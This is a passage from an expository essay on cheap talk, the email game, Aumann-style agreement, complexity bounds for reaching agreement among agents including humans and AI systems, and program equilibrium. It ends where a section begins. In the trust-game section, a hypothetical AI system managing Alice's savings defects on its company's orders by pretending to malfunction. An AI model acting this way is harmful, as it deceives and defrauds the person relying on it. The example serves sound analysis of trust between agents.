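Suppose a client knows the size θ of a delivery, and every size from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a full van) is equally likely. The client sends a message, and the van's program then reserves an amount a of space. The program's utility is −(a − θ)², which is highest when a equals θ. The client wants some room to spare, so its utility is −(a − θ − b)², where the bias b is the extra space it wants.

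If the program believed exact reports, the client would add b to the true size. A program that expected this would subtract b, which would give the client a reason to add more, so exact honesty is not an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

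To find the intervals, take a boundary t with an interval of length L below it and one of length L′ above it. When the program hears which interval the size is in, it reserves the midpoint, which is either t − L/2 or t + L′/2. A client whose delivery is exactly t must find these equally good, since otherwise some clients near the boundary would report the wrong interval. The client's ideal amount, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

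t + b = ½ × [(t − L/2) + (t + L′/2)], which simplifies to L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer when the bias b is 1/20. Three intervals of lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 if x is 2/15, so the boundaries are 2/15 (about 0.133) and 7/15 (about 0.467). Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

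If a full van holds 60 pallets, this client wants space for 3 more pallets than it needs. The client can credibly report "under 8", "8 to 28" or "over 28", and the program reserves space for 4, 18 or 44. A client with 8 pallets would like space for 11, which is equally far from 4 and 18. A client with 7 would like space for 10, which is closer to 4 than to 18, so that client tells the truth. The client is tempted only to exaggerate, so larger claims have to be vaguer to be credible.

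N intervals are possible when 2bN(N − 1) < 1, where b is the bias. As the bias grows, fewer intervals fit and their lengths become more unequal, so the program learns less.

| Bias b | Largest possible number of intervals | Program's expected squared error, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 4% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 19% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 37% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 73% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 100% |

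Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even if it also has more informative ones. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's message does not depend on what the sender knows, and the receiver ignores it. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the receiver would learn nothing from the message and the sender cannot influence a receiver who ignores it.

The bias harms the client too. Before the client learns the size of the delivery, its expected loss is the program's expected loss plus b². With a bias of 1/20, that is about 0.0184 in the three-interval equilibrium. If the client could bind itself to report the exact size, its loss would be only 0.0025.

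### When an unreliable channel helps

Making a channel less reliable can allow communication that a perfect channel would not. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) credits the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who imagined a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time.

For example, suppose a client's job is equally likely to be urgent or routine, and the firm can offer rush, standard or slow delivery. Each cell gives the client's payoff first and the firm's second.

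| | Rush | Standard | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Routine | 1, 0 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 3 |

If the client can phone, nothing it says affects the outcome. If the firm believed a client who said its job was routine, the firm would offer slow delivery, which gives the client 0. The client would therefore say the job was urgent and get 1, so the firm ignores all such claims and offers standard delivery.

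Now suppose that the client can only send a pigeon, and does so only when the job is urgent. If the pigeon arrives, the firm knows the job is urgent and offers rush delivery. If no pigeon arrives, the chance that the job is urgent is one third, and standard delivery is the firm's best offer. A client with an urgent job gets 1 on average by sending the pigeon and 0 by staying silent. A client with a routine job gets 2 by staying silent and would get 1.5 by sending the pigeon. This client does better by being honest because silence no longer proves that the job is routine. The client's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the firm's from 2.25 to 2.5.

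Blume and colleagues add this kind of noise to Crawford and Sobel's model, so the receiver sometimes gets a random message instead of the one sent. With squared losses and equally likely values, a small amount of noise can improve communication for almost every level of bias. With the right amount of noise, the players do as well as they could with any communication device, including an impartial mediator who passes messages between them.

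### Modelling the other agent's model

In an equilibrium, each side correctly predicts the other's strategy. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee's *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993) instead gives each agent a nested model of the other. The speaker models the hearer, the hearer's model of the speaker, and so on to a finite depth. It then sends the message with the highest expected utility, whether true or false. The hearer uses its own nested model to judge whether such a speaker would tell the truth. The following example, which is not theirs, illustrates the method with the van's program.

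A depot has two loading bays, and only one is working. The program running one van knows which. A second van, run by another firm's program, has to choose a bay without knowing, but its program can receive a message from the first before choosing.

Suppose the second van is carrying parts for the first firm, so the first firm's program gains 10 if the second van picks the working bay. Without a message, the second van picks correctly half the time, which is worth 5 to the first firm's program. If the second van's program believes a message with probability r and otherwise ignores it, a true message is worth 5 + 5r and a false one 5 − 5r. Telling the truth is therefore best even if the speaker is 90% sure that the hearer will ignore the message. A hearer that can follow this reasoning concludes that the message is true and believes it, and deeper modelling does not change the result.

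Now suppose that the firms are rivals and the van's program gains 10 if the second van goes to the broken bay. Whether the hearer believes a message then depends on how deeply it models the speaker.

| Depth of the hearer's model | Its assumption about the speaker | Its response | The message that would fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | believes the message | false |
| 1 | lies, to fool a hearer of depth 0 | does the opposite | true |
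| 2 | tells the truth, to fool a hearer of depth 1 | believes the message | false |

A hearer of depth 1 can therefore disbelieve a true message, and a hearer of depth 2 can believe a false one. The speaker can also reason too deeply. If it tells the truth because it expects a hearer of depth 1 to disbelieve it, a naive hearer will believe the message and drive straight to the working bay.

If the speaker thinks the hearer is equally likely to follow the message or to do the opposite, every message is worth 5, the same as silence, so the speaker should not send one if doing so takes any effort. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee similarly find that their agents often have reason to communicate even though the hearer may not believe them, but that in some situations the chance of disbelief makes communication useless.

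The client with the pallets shares only some of the program's interests. A client who expects the van's program to believe exact reports adds 3 pallets to the true number. A program that expects this subtracts 3 and reserves the right amount of space. If the client foresees the subtraction and adds 6, a program one step ahead subtracts 6. The program can thus learn the exact size of a delivery, unless the delivery is so large that the inflated report runs up against the limit of 60. No equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model allows the program to learn this much. But the program has to know how far ahead the client has reasoned. If the client is one step ahead instead, the program reserves space for 3 pallets too many.

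### The electronic mail game

Communication can fail even when both sides want the same thing and no one can lie. Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the electronic mail game. The version here comes from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014).

Two generals must each decide whether to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. If the enemy is weak and both generals attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or who attacks a strong enemy, gets −2. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is weak. If it is, the first general's computer automatically sends an email to the second general's computer, which confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each general then sees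 only how many messages their own computer has sent.

Suppose that the first general's computer has sent five messages. There are two possible reasons why the exchange stopped:

- The fifth message got lost, with probability ε.
- The fifth message arrived, but the reply to it got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε.

The probability that the general's own message was the one lost is therefore

ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = 1/(2 − ε).

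This probability is always more than one half, because a reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.503. The calculation is the same for the second general and for any number of messages above zero.

Rubinstein showed that neither general ever attacks. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) sets out the induction with slightly different payoffs. Strzalecki's version runs as follows.

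1. If the enemy is strong, the first general knows this and does not attack.
2. If the second general has received nothing, the enemy is strong with probability 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99% when ε = 0.01. The second general does not attack.
3. Suppose the first general has sent one message and received no reply. With probability 1/(2 − ε), the message never arrived and the second general will not attack. Writing z for this probability, attacking is worth at most (1 − z) − 2z = 1 − 3z. This is less than −½ because z is more than one half, so the first general does not attack.
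4. Suppose the second general has received one message and sent one confirmation. With the same probability z, the confirmation got lost, which leaves the first general in the position described in step 3. The second general does not attack either.
5. The same argument applies after two messages, three messages and so on.

If ε = 0.01 and the enemy is weak, an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost. The generals still do not attack, although attacking together would be best for both.

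The confirmations cause the problem, because the first general has a new reason for doubt when one fails to arrive. If the first computer sent a single message and the second sent nothing back, the first general could attack whenever the enemy was weak, and the second whenever the message arrived. The first general would expect a payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 from attacking, and neither general would have a reason to change plans.

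The generals never have common knowledge that the enemy is weak. Common knowledge would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the first computer has sent two messages and the second has sent one. Both generals then know that the enemy is weak, and each knows that the other knows. But the second general cannot tell whether its computer's confirmation arrived, so it does not know that the first general knows that the second knows. Each further message adds a level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages is enough for common knowledge.

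*Faulty Communication* finds that this result still holds when the messages have more realistic timing, and when larger groups meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold if players can choose whether to communicate. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) applies a similar argument to agents in a network, where distance along a narrow path takes the place of the number of messages.

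### Generals who stop reasoning early

Rubinstein considered his result paradoxical because he did not believe that people who had exchanged many messages would refuse to attack. He suggested that people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki turns this suggestion into a model in which each player has a level. Players at level 0 follow a fixed rule, here "always attack", and players at any higher level choose the best response to players at lower levels.

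At level 1, the first general attacks unless the enemy is strong, and the second attacks unless no message has arrived. At level 2, the first general has a harder decision after sending one message and receiving no reply. If that message got lost, a level-1 opponent will not attack but a level-0 opponent will. Let p be the probability that the first general gives to facing a level-1 opponent. The attack then fails with probability p/(2 − ε), and it is worth making if this is at most one third, which means that

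p ≤ (2 − ε)/3.

With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.66, so a general who thinks the opponent is 60% likely to be at level 1 should attack, but one who thinks this is 80% likely should not.

At higher levels, the result depends on what players believe about one another. In one common model, players at level k are certain that their opponent is at level k − 1. Strzalecki shows that the first general then attacks after receiving more than k/2 messages, and the second after receiving more than (k − 1)/2. At level 10, the first general needs six messages and the second needs five. The required number grows without limit as the level rises, so no single number of messages is enough for players at every level.

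In another common model, players at high levels spread their beliefs over all the levels below them. Strzalecki proves that this model has an equilibrium in which some finite number of messages is enough for players at every level to attack. The proof requires only that players do not keep putting more than (2 − ε)/3 of their probability on opponents close to their own level as that level rises. Players can still coordinate if less than a third of them can reason without limit and those players know this. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on what it believes about the other's limits. Removing the limit on its own reasoning without changing those beliefs would not change what it does.

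Limited reasoning makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it, because the outcome depends on the rule that level-0 players follow. Players can still coordinate if those at level 0 hold back for the first hundred messages, as long as they attack after that. But if level-0 players never attack, nobody at a higher level does either.

Experiments give some support to models of limited depth. Strzalecki describes one by Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the game repeatedly with changing partners. In the early rounds, everyone who saw six or more messages attacked. In later rounds, people required more messages, until they required more than the experiment allowed. They may have had time to reason further, or learned that others did. *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) shows that models of limited depth also predict the main results of other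 coordinated-attack experiments, where equilibrium theory wrongly predicts the effects of public and private information.

Agents may also coordinate because they don't count messages exactly. *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002) examines players who skip some steps of the induction because they cannot distinguish every number of messages. Suppose the second general notices only whether any message arrived, and attacks if one did. The first general attacks after receiving at least one confirmation. When a message has arrived, the second general believes the first general will fail to attack only if the first confirmation was lost, which has probability ε. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 1 − 3ε, or 0.97 when ε = 0.01. The paper also describes a model by Binmore and Samuelson in which players give up some payoff to send and observe messages, and coordination is again stable.

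In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that rational generals can attack. The models assume that both generals are rational and that this is common knowledge between them. Lederman would drop the second assumption because it leads the models to predict inaction where coordinating would be rational.

### Speakers who want the same thing whatever the truth

The client with the pallets wants more space when the delivery is larger, so its reports can be informative. Some speakers have preferences that do not depend on the truth. A seller, for example, may care only about profit, not which product suits the buyer. Economists have constructed equilibria in which such a speaker is informative anyway, because it is exactly indifferent between its messages. Barton (2026) proves in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games* that these equilibria disappear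 if the speaker's preferences are even slightly private.

In one of Barton's examples, a seller can publicly burn money while recommending a product. The seller earns 5 on a bicycle and 8 on a scooter. The buyer accepts a recommendation for the bicycle only if the seller burns 5, and for the scooter only if the seller burns 8. The seller is left with nothing either way, and so has no incentive to recommend the wrong product.

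Now suppose the buyer does not know the exact profits, which are really 5.1 and 7.9. The seller keeps 0.1 by recommending the bicycle and loses 0.1 by recommending the scooter, so it recommends the bicycle to everyone. The buyer cannot fix this by asking for different amounts, because the amounts would have to match the profits exactly, and the probability of guessing them is zero.

The general theorem assumes that the speaker's preferences follow a probability density, so no exact set of preferences has positive probability. The hearer's response rule determines which outcomes the speaker can bring about. The highest utility the speaker can reach is a convex function of the speaker's preferences. Such a function has a single well-defined slope at almost every point, and at those points only one outcome is best. Almost every speaker therefore has one favourite outcome, aims for it whatever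 the truth is, and reveals nothing about the truth. The principle behind this, which Barton states for all strategies, is that agents ignore private information unless it affects their own payoffs or helps them predict what others will do.

The theorem applies to equilibria in which the speaker's preferences do not depend on the facts being reported. It holds whether the speaker uses cheap talk or burns money, and even if the hearer can commit in advance to a way of responding. With cheap talk, the speaker may still tell the truth, but only if the hearer's response does not depend on it.

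The theorem does not affect the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel, because their sender cares about the true value. Only a client exactly on a boundary is indifferent between two reports, which has probability zero. If the program is slightly unsure of the client's bias, nearly all clients still strictly prefer the same report. The same holds for the client with the pigeon, who has different preferences for urgent and routine jobs.

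Barton describes two ways to repair the affected equilibria. One is to make the speaker's payoff depend on the truth. If the seller also values a satisfied buyer at 0.3, recommending the scooter when it is the right product is worth 0.2, compared with 0.1 for recommending the bicycle, so honesty is strictly best again. The other is to give the hearer some independent evidence, so that the speaker's information helps the speaker predict how the hearer will react to each message. Neither repair always works. Barton found earlier that, in many cases, giving the speaker a small stake in the hearer's welfare is not enough for cheap talk, and burning money is essential.

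The same principle limits trust as reliance in repeated games. Suppose that several firms each contribute between 0 and 1 to road repairs every month, that each unit contributed is worth 0.6 to every firm, and that firms value next month's payoffs at 0.9 times this month's. Each firm watches one other firm and reduces its own next contribution by 0.74 for every unit the other withheld. A firm that withholds a unit gains 0.4 now and loses about 0.4 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.74) next month. The firms are therefore indifferent about how much to contribute, so they are willing to carry out the punishment.

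However, if repairs are worth 0.59 to a firm this month, withholding a unit saves it 0.41, and it contributes nothing. If they are worth 0.61, withholding saves only 0.39, and the firm contributes everything. Its choice doesn't depend on what it saw the other firm do in either case, so the threat of punishment is empty.

Barton suggests replacing this strategy with one in which a firm that holds back atones by contributing in full for one month while the others reduce their contributions. The guilty firm can then use its private knowledge of its lapse to predict what the others will do. If the firms observe contributions with some error, they must also sometimes hold back at random. Otherwise, each firm would dismiss a low reading as an observation error.

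## How much communication and computation does agreement take?

Two honest agents with a reliable channel could settle any disagreement about the facts by telling each other everything they know, but this could take far too long if each has years of records. Economists and computer scientists have therefore studied agents who exchange only their estimates of the quantity they disagree about. They ask whether such agents will come to agree, how many messages this takes and how much computation each message requires.

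### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Both people must update correctly on what they have observed, but neither has to know what the other observed. Common knowledge means the same thing here as in the electronic mail game.

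To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability is p and Bob's is q. Take all the states of the world compatible with their common knowledge. Alice's possible observations divide these states into groups, and in every group her probability is p, so the average over all the states is also p. Bob's observations divide the same states into different groups, and the same reasoning gives an average of q. Both averages use the same prior over the same states, so p equals q.

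To see how agents might reach this point, suppose that a client's chance of renewing a contract starts at zero, rises by 2/3 if the client has paid its bills, and rises by 1/3 if every delivery was on time. The two conditions are independent, and each has probability 1/2. The firm's accounts program has the payment records, and the van's program has the delivery records. The client has paid, but one delivery was late.

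1. The accounts program does not know about the deliveries, so it reports 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.
2. The van's program had estimated 1/3. It infers from the report that the client has paid, and replies with 2/3.
3. The accounts program infers that a delivery was late, and changes its estimate to 2/3.

Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), uses the same formula to show that agents generally need messages in both directions. After its first report, the accounts program assigns equal probability to replies of 1 and 2/3, which average to 5/6, its own estimate. Aaronson points out that this would be strange in a human conversation. If Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice answers that the chance is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%.

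An agent can also convey new information by repeating an earlier estimate. Suppose that a parcel is equally likely to be in any of nine bays, and two programs estimate the chance that it is in bay 3 or 4. The first program can tell only whether the parcel is in bays 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and the second only whether it is in bays 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups the other can distinguish. If the parcel is in bay 1, the first program reports 1/3 and the second reports 1/2, which tells the first that the parcel is in bays 1–4. If the first program had known that the parcel was in bays 4–6, it would now be certain of bay 4 and report 1. It reports 1/3 again, so the second program rules out bay 4 and lowers its own estimate to 1/3.

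### How many messages are enough

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many possible states. Aaronson asked how long approximate agreement takes. Suppose the quantity lies between 0 and 1, and two agents with a common prior take turns reporting their estimates. At some point within the first 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

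The agents need at most 64 messages to agree within 0.25 with a probability of 75%, and at most 1,000 to agree within 0.1 with a probability of 90%. These limits don't depend on how much each agent knows. By contrast, two agents with n bits of data each would typically have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to compute an arbitrary function of all their data, even roughly. Agreement can take much less communication because the agents' shared estimate doesn't have to match the one they would reach by pooling their data.

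The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all initially possible states. In the renewal example, the accounts program's first report is either 5/6 or 1/6, so the average square is about 0.361. The reply is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, with an average square of about 0.389. The increase, about 0.028, equals the average squared difference between the report and the reply, (1/6)². The same equation holds whenever an agent updates on the other's latest report. So while the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

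Agents can reach agreement without sending their full estimates, which could have any number of decimal places. In a version by Aaronson, each message has only two bits. The agent says whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary observer who has heard the conversation and has no other evidence. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), although the proof multiplies it by 3,072, a factor that Aaronson did not try to reduce.

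Reporting estimates is not always the fastest method. Aaronson constructs cases in which each report settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so the agents need almost 1/ε² messages. Each agent could instead send its data in a single message, adding more random noise to each successive item. The increasing noise leaves many small disagreements, which mostly cancel, whereas stopping partway would leave a full-sized disagreement from the last item sent. For a fixed δ, one message of a few bits from each agent is then enough in these cases, however small ε is. Aaronson's best lower limit on communication for all methods grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

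With N agents who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, the number of messages is at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

All these limits assume that talking is harmless. If each message had a 0.1% chance of disrupting the van's computation, a conversation of 64 messages would disrupt it about 6% of the time, and one of 1,000 messages about 63% of the time.

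### Imitating a perfect reasoner

The agents in these proofs calculate every estimate exactly. If 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe the world, this means working with a prior over 2^10,000 states. Aaronson therefore asked whether agents with limited computing power could reach agreement in the same way.

Aaronson requires the agents to imitate perfect Bayesian reasoners so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees everything the agents know and every message they send, is almost unable to tell the difference. Agreement alone would be too easy a test, since two agents who always answered 1/3 would agree at once.

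The agents must be able to calculate the quantity for any given state of the world, and to draw random samples of what either agent might know, given what the other knew before the conversation. Sampling gives only approximate estimates. If a message depends on whether an estimate is above some threshold, and the exact estimate is barely above it, an agent could need an enormous number of samples to choose the right message. Aaronson solves this by having even perfect reasoners add a little random noise to each report, so that nearly equal estimates produce nearly the same distribution of messages. The noise at most doubles the limit on the number of messages, to 2/(δε²).

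Before the conversation, the van's program draws many samples of what the accounts program might know. For each sample, it draws many samples of what the accounts program would then think the van's program might know, and so on, with one layer for each message. As the real messages arrive, it averages over the samples, giving less weight to those that make the messages unlikely.

The size of this tree is independent of how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the agents need only a 50% chance of agreeing to within half the scale (ε = δ = 1/2), there can be 16 layers. With only 100 samples at each branching point, the tree would contain about 10^32 samples. The proof requires far more than 100, because few samples will fit a message that the recipient thought improbable. Aaronson puts the total at more than 2^36,864 calls to the two basic abilities,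 a number with over 11,000 digits.

Aaronson expects better methods to reduce this number, partly because real agents could probably draw samples that already fit the messages they have heard. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and his argument is convincing for the number of messages. For computation, the result shows only that the work does not grow with the agents' knowledge, and no agent could do as much work as the proof requires.

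Aaronson concluded that people go on disagreeing because they don't share a common prior, although he had expected the explanation to be limits on communication or computation. He questions why an adult's opinions should come from updating the prior they had at two months old. The theorems of Demski and colleagues similarly assume that an agent and its later self have the same prior. The economist Robin Hanson has asked what grounds anyone has for favouring their own prior over someone else's. Aaronson replies that working out what you would believe under another person's prior is very different from believing it.

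The paper also leaves open a problem for embedded agents. Each agent has to reason about everything the other might know, including what the other knows about it. If each has n bits of memory, neither can represent every possible state of both. Aaronson suggests that only a small part of each memory will be relevant to any one topic, but does not claim this solves the problem.

### Many agents, many tasks and no common prior

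In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) drops the common prior and models AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, as agreement between agents. There are N agents, some people and some AI systems, and M tasks. Each task has an objective that gives every possible state a score from 0 to 1, for example for how well an answer protects someone's privacy. Each agent calculates its expected score for each task from its own prior. The agents succeed if, for every task, their expected scores are within ε of one another with high probability.

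Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of messages on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. The first term comes from agents whose priors differ. They exchange messages until their remaining opinions are ones that a single common prior could have produced. Until then, every N messages or so must teach at least one agent something new, and each agent can rule out states fewer than D times, which gives a total of about N × N × D messages per task. In the worst case they go on until everyone knows the exact state, when different priors no longer matter. The second term comes from Aaronson's method for several agents, which they can use from then on.

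Without a common prior, the amount of communication needed depends on D, the number of possible states of the task, whereas in Aaronson's result it does not. For one task and two agents, the formula becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the task, D is about a billion, and each additional fact doubles it.

These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer messages. A revised version, Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), also gives three lower bounds on the number of bits in the hardest cases:

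| Methods covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| all | MN² log(1/ε) |
| those that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| those that build a common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes beliefs by more than a fixed factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Here ν measures how far apart the priors are. Only the last bound grows with the number of states, D, so a method outside that class might still avoid this dependence.

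The bounds are much larger for agents with limited computing power. Nayebi extends Aaronson's sampling trees and noisy reports to this setting, where the noise represents messages that obscure an agent's intent. The running time is exponential in D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi's bound on the number of calls has about 19 trillion digits, while Aaronson's estimate for essentially the same case has about 11,000. Nayebi's figure is larger because it comes from a looser proof that has to cover any number of agents. Both figures are upper bounds on the calls needed.

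Nayebi proves one lower bound for sampling trees. Two agents may have priors that differ only over a state so rare that they need on the order of e^D samples to find it. Nayebi infers that an AI system will inevitably find exploitable flaws in its objectives, and recommends that overseers concentrate on the most dangerous states instead of trying to cover all of them. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is about how agents sample one another's beliefs and does not model a system exploiting flaws in its objectives.

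Nayebi's main conclusion is that encoding "all human values" is intractable, so people will have to agree on a short list. The general lower bound supports part of this. In the hardest cases, going from 10 objectives to 10,000 multiplies the necessary communication by a thousand, however intelligent the agents are. But this growth is only linear in the number of objectives. It becomes exponential if the number of separate objectives is itself exponential, for instance if there is one for every possible state. The theorem does not establish whether human values are like that, or whether agreement on some of them would make agreement on others easier.

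### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) avoids both the common prior and the enormous trees by requiring less of the agents. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about each patient. They take turns giving a prediction between 0 and 1 until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then learn the actual outcome. They repeat this with a new patient each day.

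When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Collina and colleagues require this to hold separately for each value of the other side's previous message. Among the days when the model predicts 0.4 and the doctor replies 0.7 in a given round, the outcome must average 0.7. A perfect Bayesian would be calibrated given the whole conversation, which is far more demanding because, with ten possible predictions, there are 100 message-reply pairs but 10^20 possible conversations of 20 messages.

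If both sides meet this condition, over a long enough series of days they agree within about 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. The proof resembles Aaronson's. On the days when the model predicts 0.4 and the doctor answers 0.7, the doctor's average squared error is lower than the model's by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09. Every large disagreement therefore reduces the error, which cannot fall below zero, so the number of large disagreements is limited. Bayesians with a correct common prior always satisfy the condition, so Collina and colleagues also recover Aaronson's limit for a single conversation, up to a constant factor.

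An efficient algorithm can turn any predictive model into a suitable partner, but it needs a lot of feedback. The number of days before the guarantee applies grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is already about 262,000 when ε = δ = 1/4. A model used in many hospitals might be applied to that many patients, but a single doctor would not see that many. The guarantee also requires the doctor to be calibrated, which the algorithm cannot ensure.

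| | Aaronson | Nayebi | Collina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | shared | may differ | not needed |
| Do the agents learn the outcomes? | no | no | yes, after each conversation |
| Limit on messages | independent of the number of states | grows with the number of states | independent of the number of states, on most days |
| Time for bounded agents | exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶) | exponential in the number of states | polynomial |

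Nayebi also compares the frameworks, and credits *Tractable Agreement Protocols* with fewer strengths because it does not cover several tasks, noisy messages or lower bounds. Nayebi gives both frameworks the same mark for handling bounded agents, although one needs polynomial time and the other exponential time. The comparison also omits the feedback that makes the faster method possible. A doctor soon learns whether a patient recovered, but an agent deciding whether to trust a successor with an irreversible choice may never have a series of similar cases to learn from.

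### Agreeing without being right

Agents can agree immediately without having combined their information. Suppose that a road is open exactly when two sensors give the same reading, and that the readings are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two programs each see a different sensor. Each program estimates a 1/2 chance that the road is open, and learning the other's estimate gives it no new information. If they shared their readings, they would know whether the road is open. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this form to show that agreement isn't enough. Requiring calibration doesn't help here, because a constant prediction of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated.

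*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition that excludes such cases. Whenever some rule that uses both agents' information predicts better than a constant guess, at least one agent alone must be able to predict slightly better than a constant guess. The sensors violate this condition, since each is useless without the other. The bills and deliveries satisfy it, because each affects the chance of renewal separately. Collina and colleagues prove that Bayesians with a common and correct prior who reach agreement predict at least as well as the best linear formula that uses all their information. For the sensors, that formula is the constant 1/2.

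Agents who share a prior can also share its mistakes. The probability of 1 − δ in Aaronson's theorem is based on their shared prior, so it measures how strongly they expect to agree and doesn't measure whether they will be right. If both programs start out nearly certain that a dangerously flooded road is safe, they will quickly agree to drive on it. Calibration offers some protection, because repeated floods would expose the error. However, its guarantee excludes a fraction δ of the days, which might be those when the decision matters most.

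Agreement justifies trust as deference if two agents have the same goals and agree on the value of every option, because neither then loses anything by letting the other choose. Agreement on one quantity is not enough. The van's program may agree with the accounts program that the first contract is worth 100 but disagree about the second, so it could disagree with the choice between them. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* addresses this with a version in which the doctor and the model name the treatment each rates best instead of giving probabilities. They reach approximate agreement in about 1/(δε) rounds.

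In that version, both sides judge treatments by the doctor's utility function. The model's predictions help identify what would serve the doctor's goals, but they do not show what the model would do if it could choose for itself. Two rival firms may agree exactly on what a contract is worth while each tries to take it from the other, so their agreement gives neither a reason to rely on the other. The rivalry may even undermine their agreement, since a firm has a reason to misreport its estimate if it expects its rival to act on it.

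## What can players trust when they can read or simulate each other's programs?

Two rivals who agree on all the facts still have to decide whether to rely on each other. Economists study this decision with the trust game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, describe a version in which Alice has 100,000 dollars in savings and can let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage them. If the system cooperates, it earns 50,000 dollars, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes all 150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

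| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice loses nothing on average by trusting Bobble if it cooperates at least 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 25 = 0.2 × 100. But if she trusts Bobble, it gets 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating. She therefore walks out in every Nash equilibrium of a single round, and both get nothing. A promise from Bobble would be cheap talk, because Bobble would make the same promise whatever it planned to do. But if a program makes Bobble's decision, Alice may be able to learn what Bobble will do by examining the program.

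### Programs that compare texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who submit programs to a shared computer. The computer can run a program, but it can also treat it as a text and compare it with another. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets 0. Suppose both players submit this program:

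- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

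The same method works in the trust game. Both players submit the same program, which makes Alice trust and Bobble cooperate if the two submitted programs match, and makes Alice walk out if they don't. Bobble then gets 25 by submitting the agreed program and nothing by submitting another.

Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could achieve by some choice of strategies, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the trust game that minimum is 0 for both players, so unequal payoffs are possible too. For example, if Bobble's copy defected one time in six, Alice would get about 4.2 and Bobble about 45.8. The theorem doesn't determine which program text the players will choose, and they must settle on it in advance.

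The players must also have agreed on the program's exact text. If one player adds a comment, or writes the program in Python instead of C++, the texts differ and both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies.

### Programs that look for proofs

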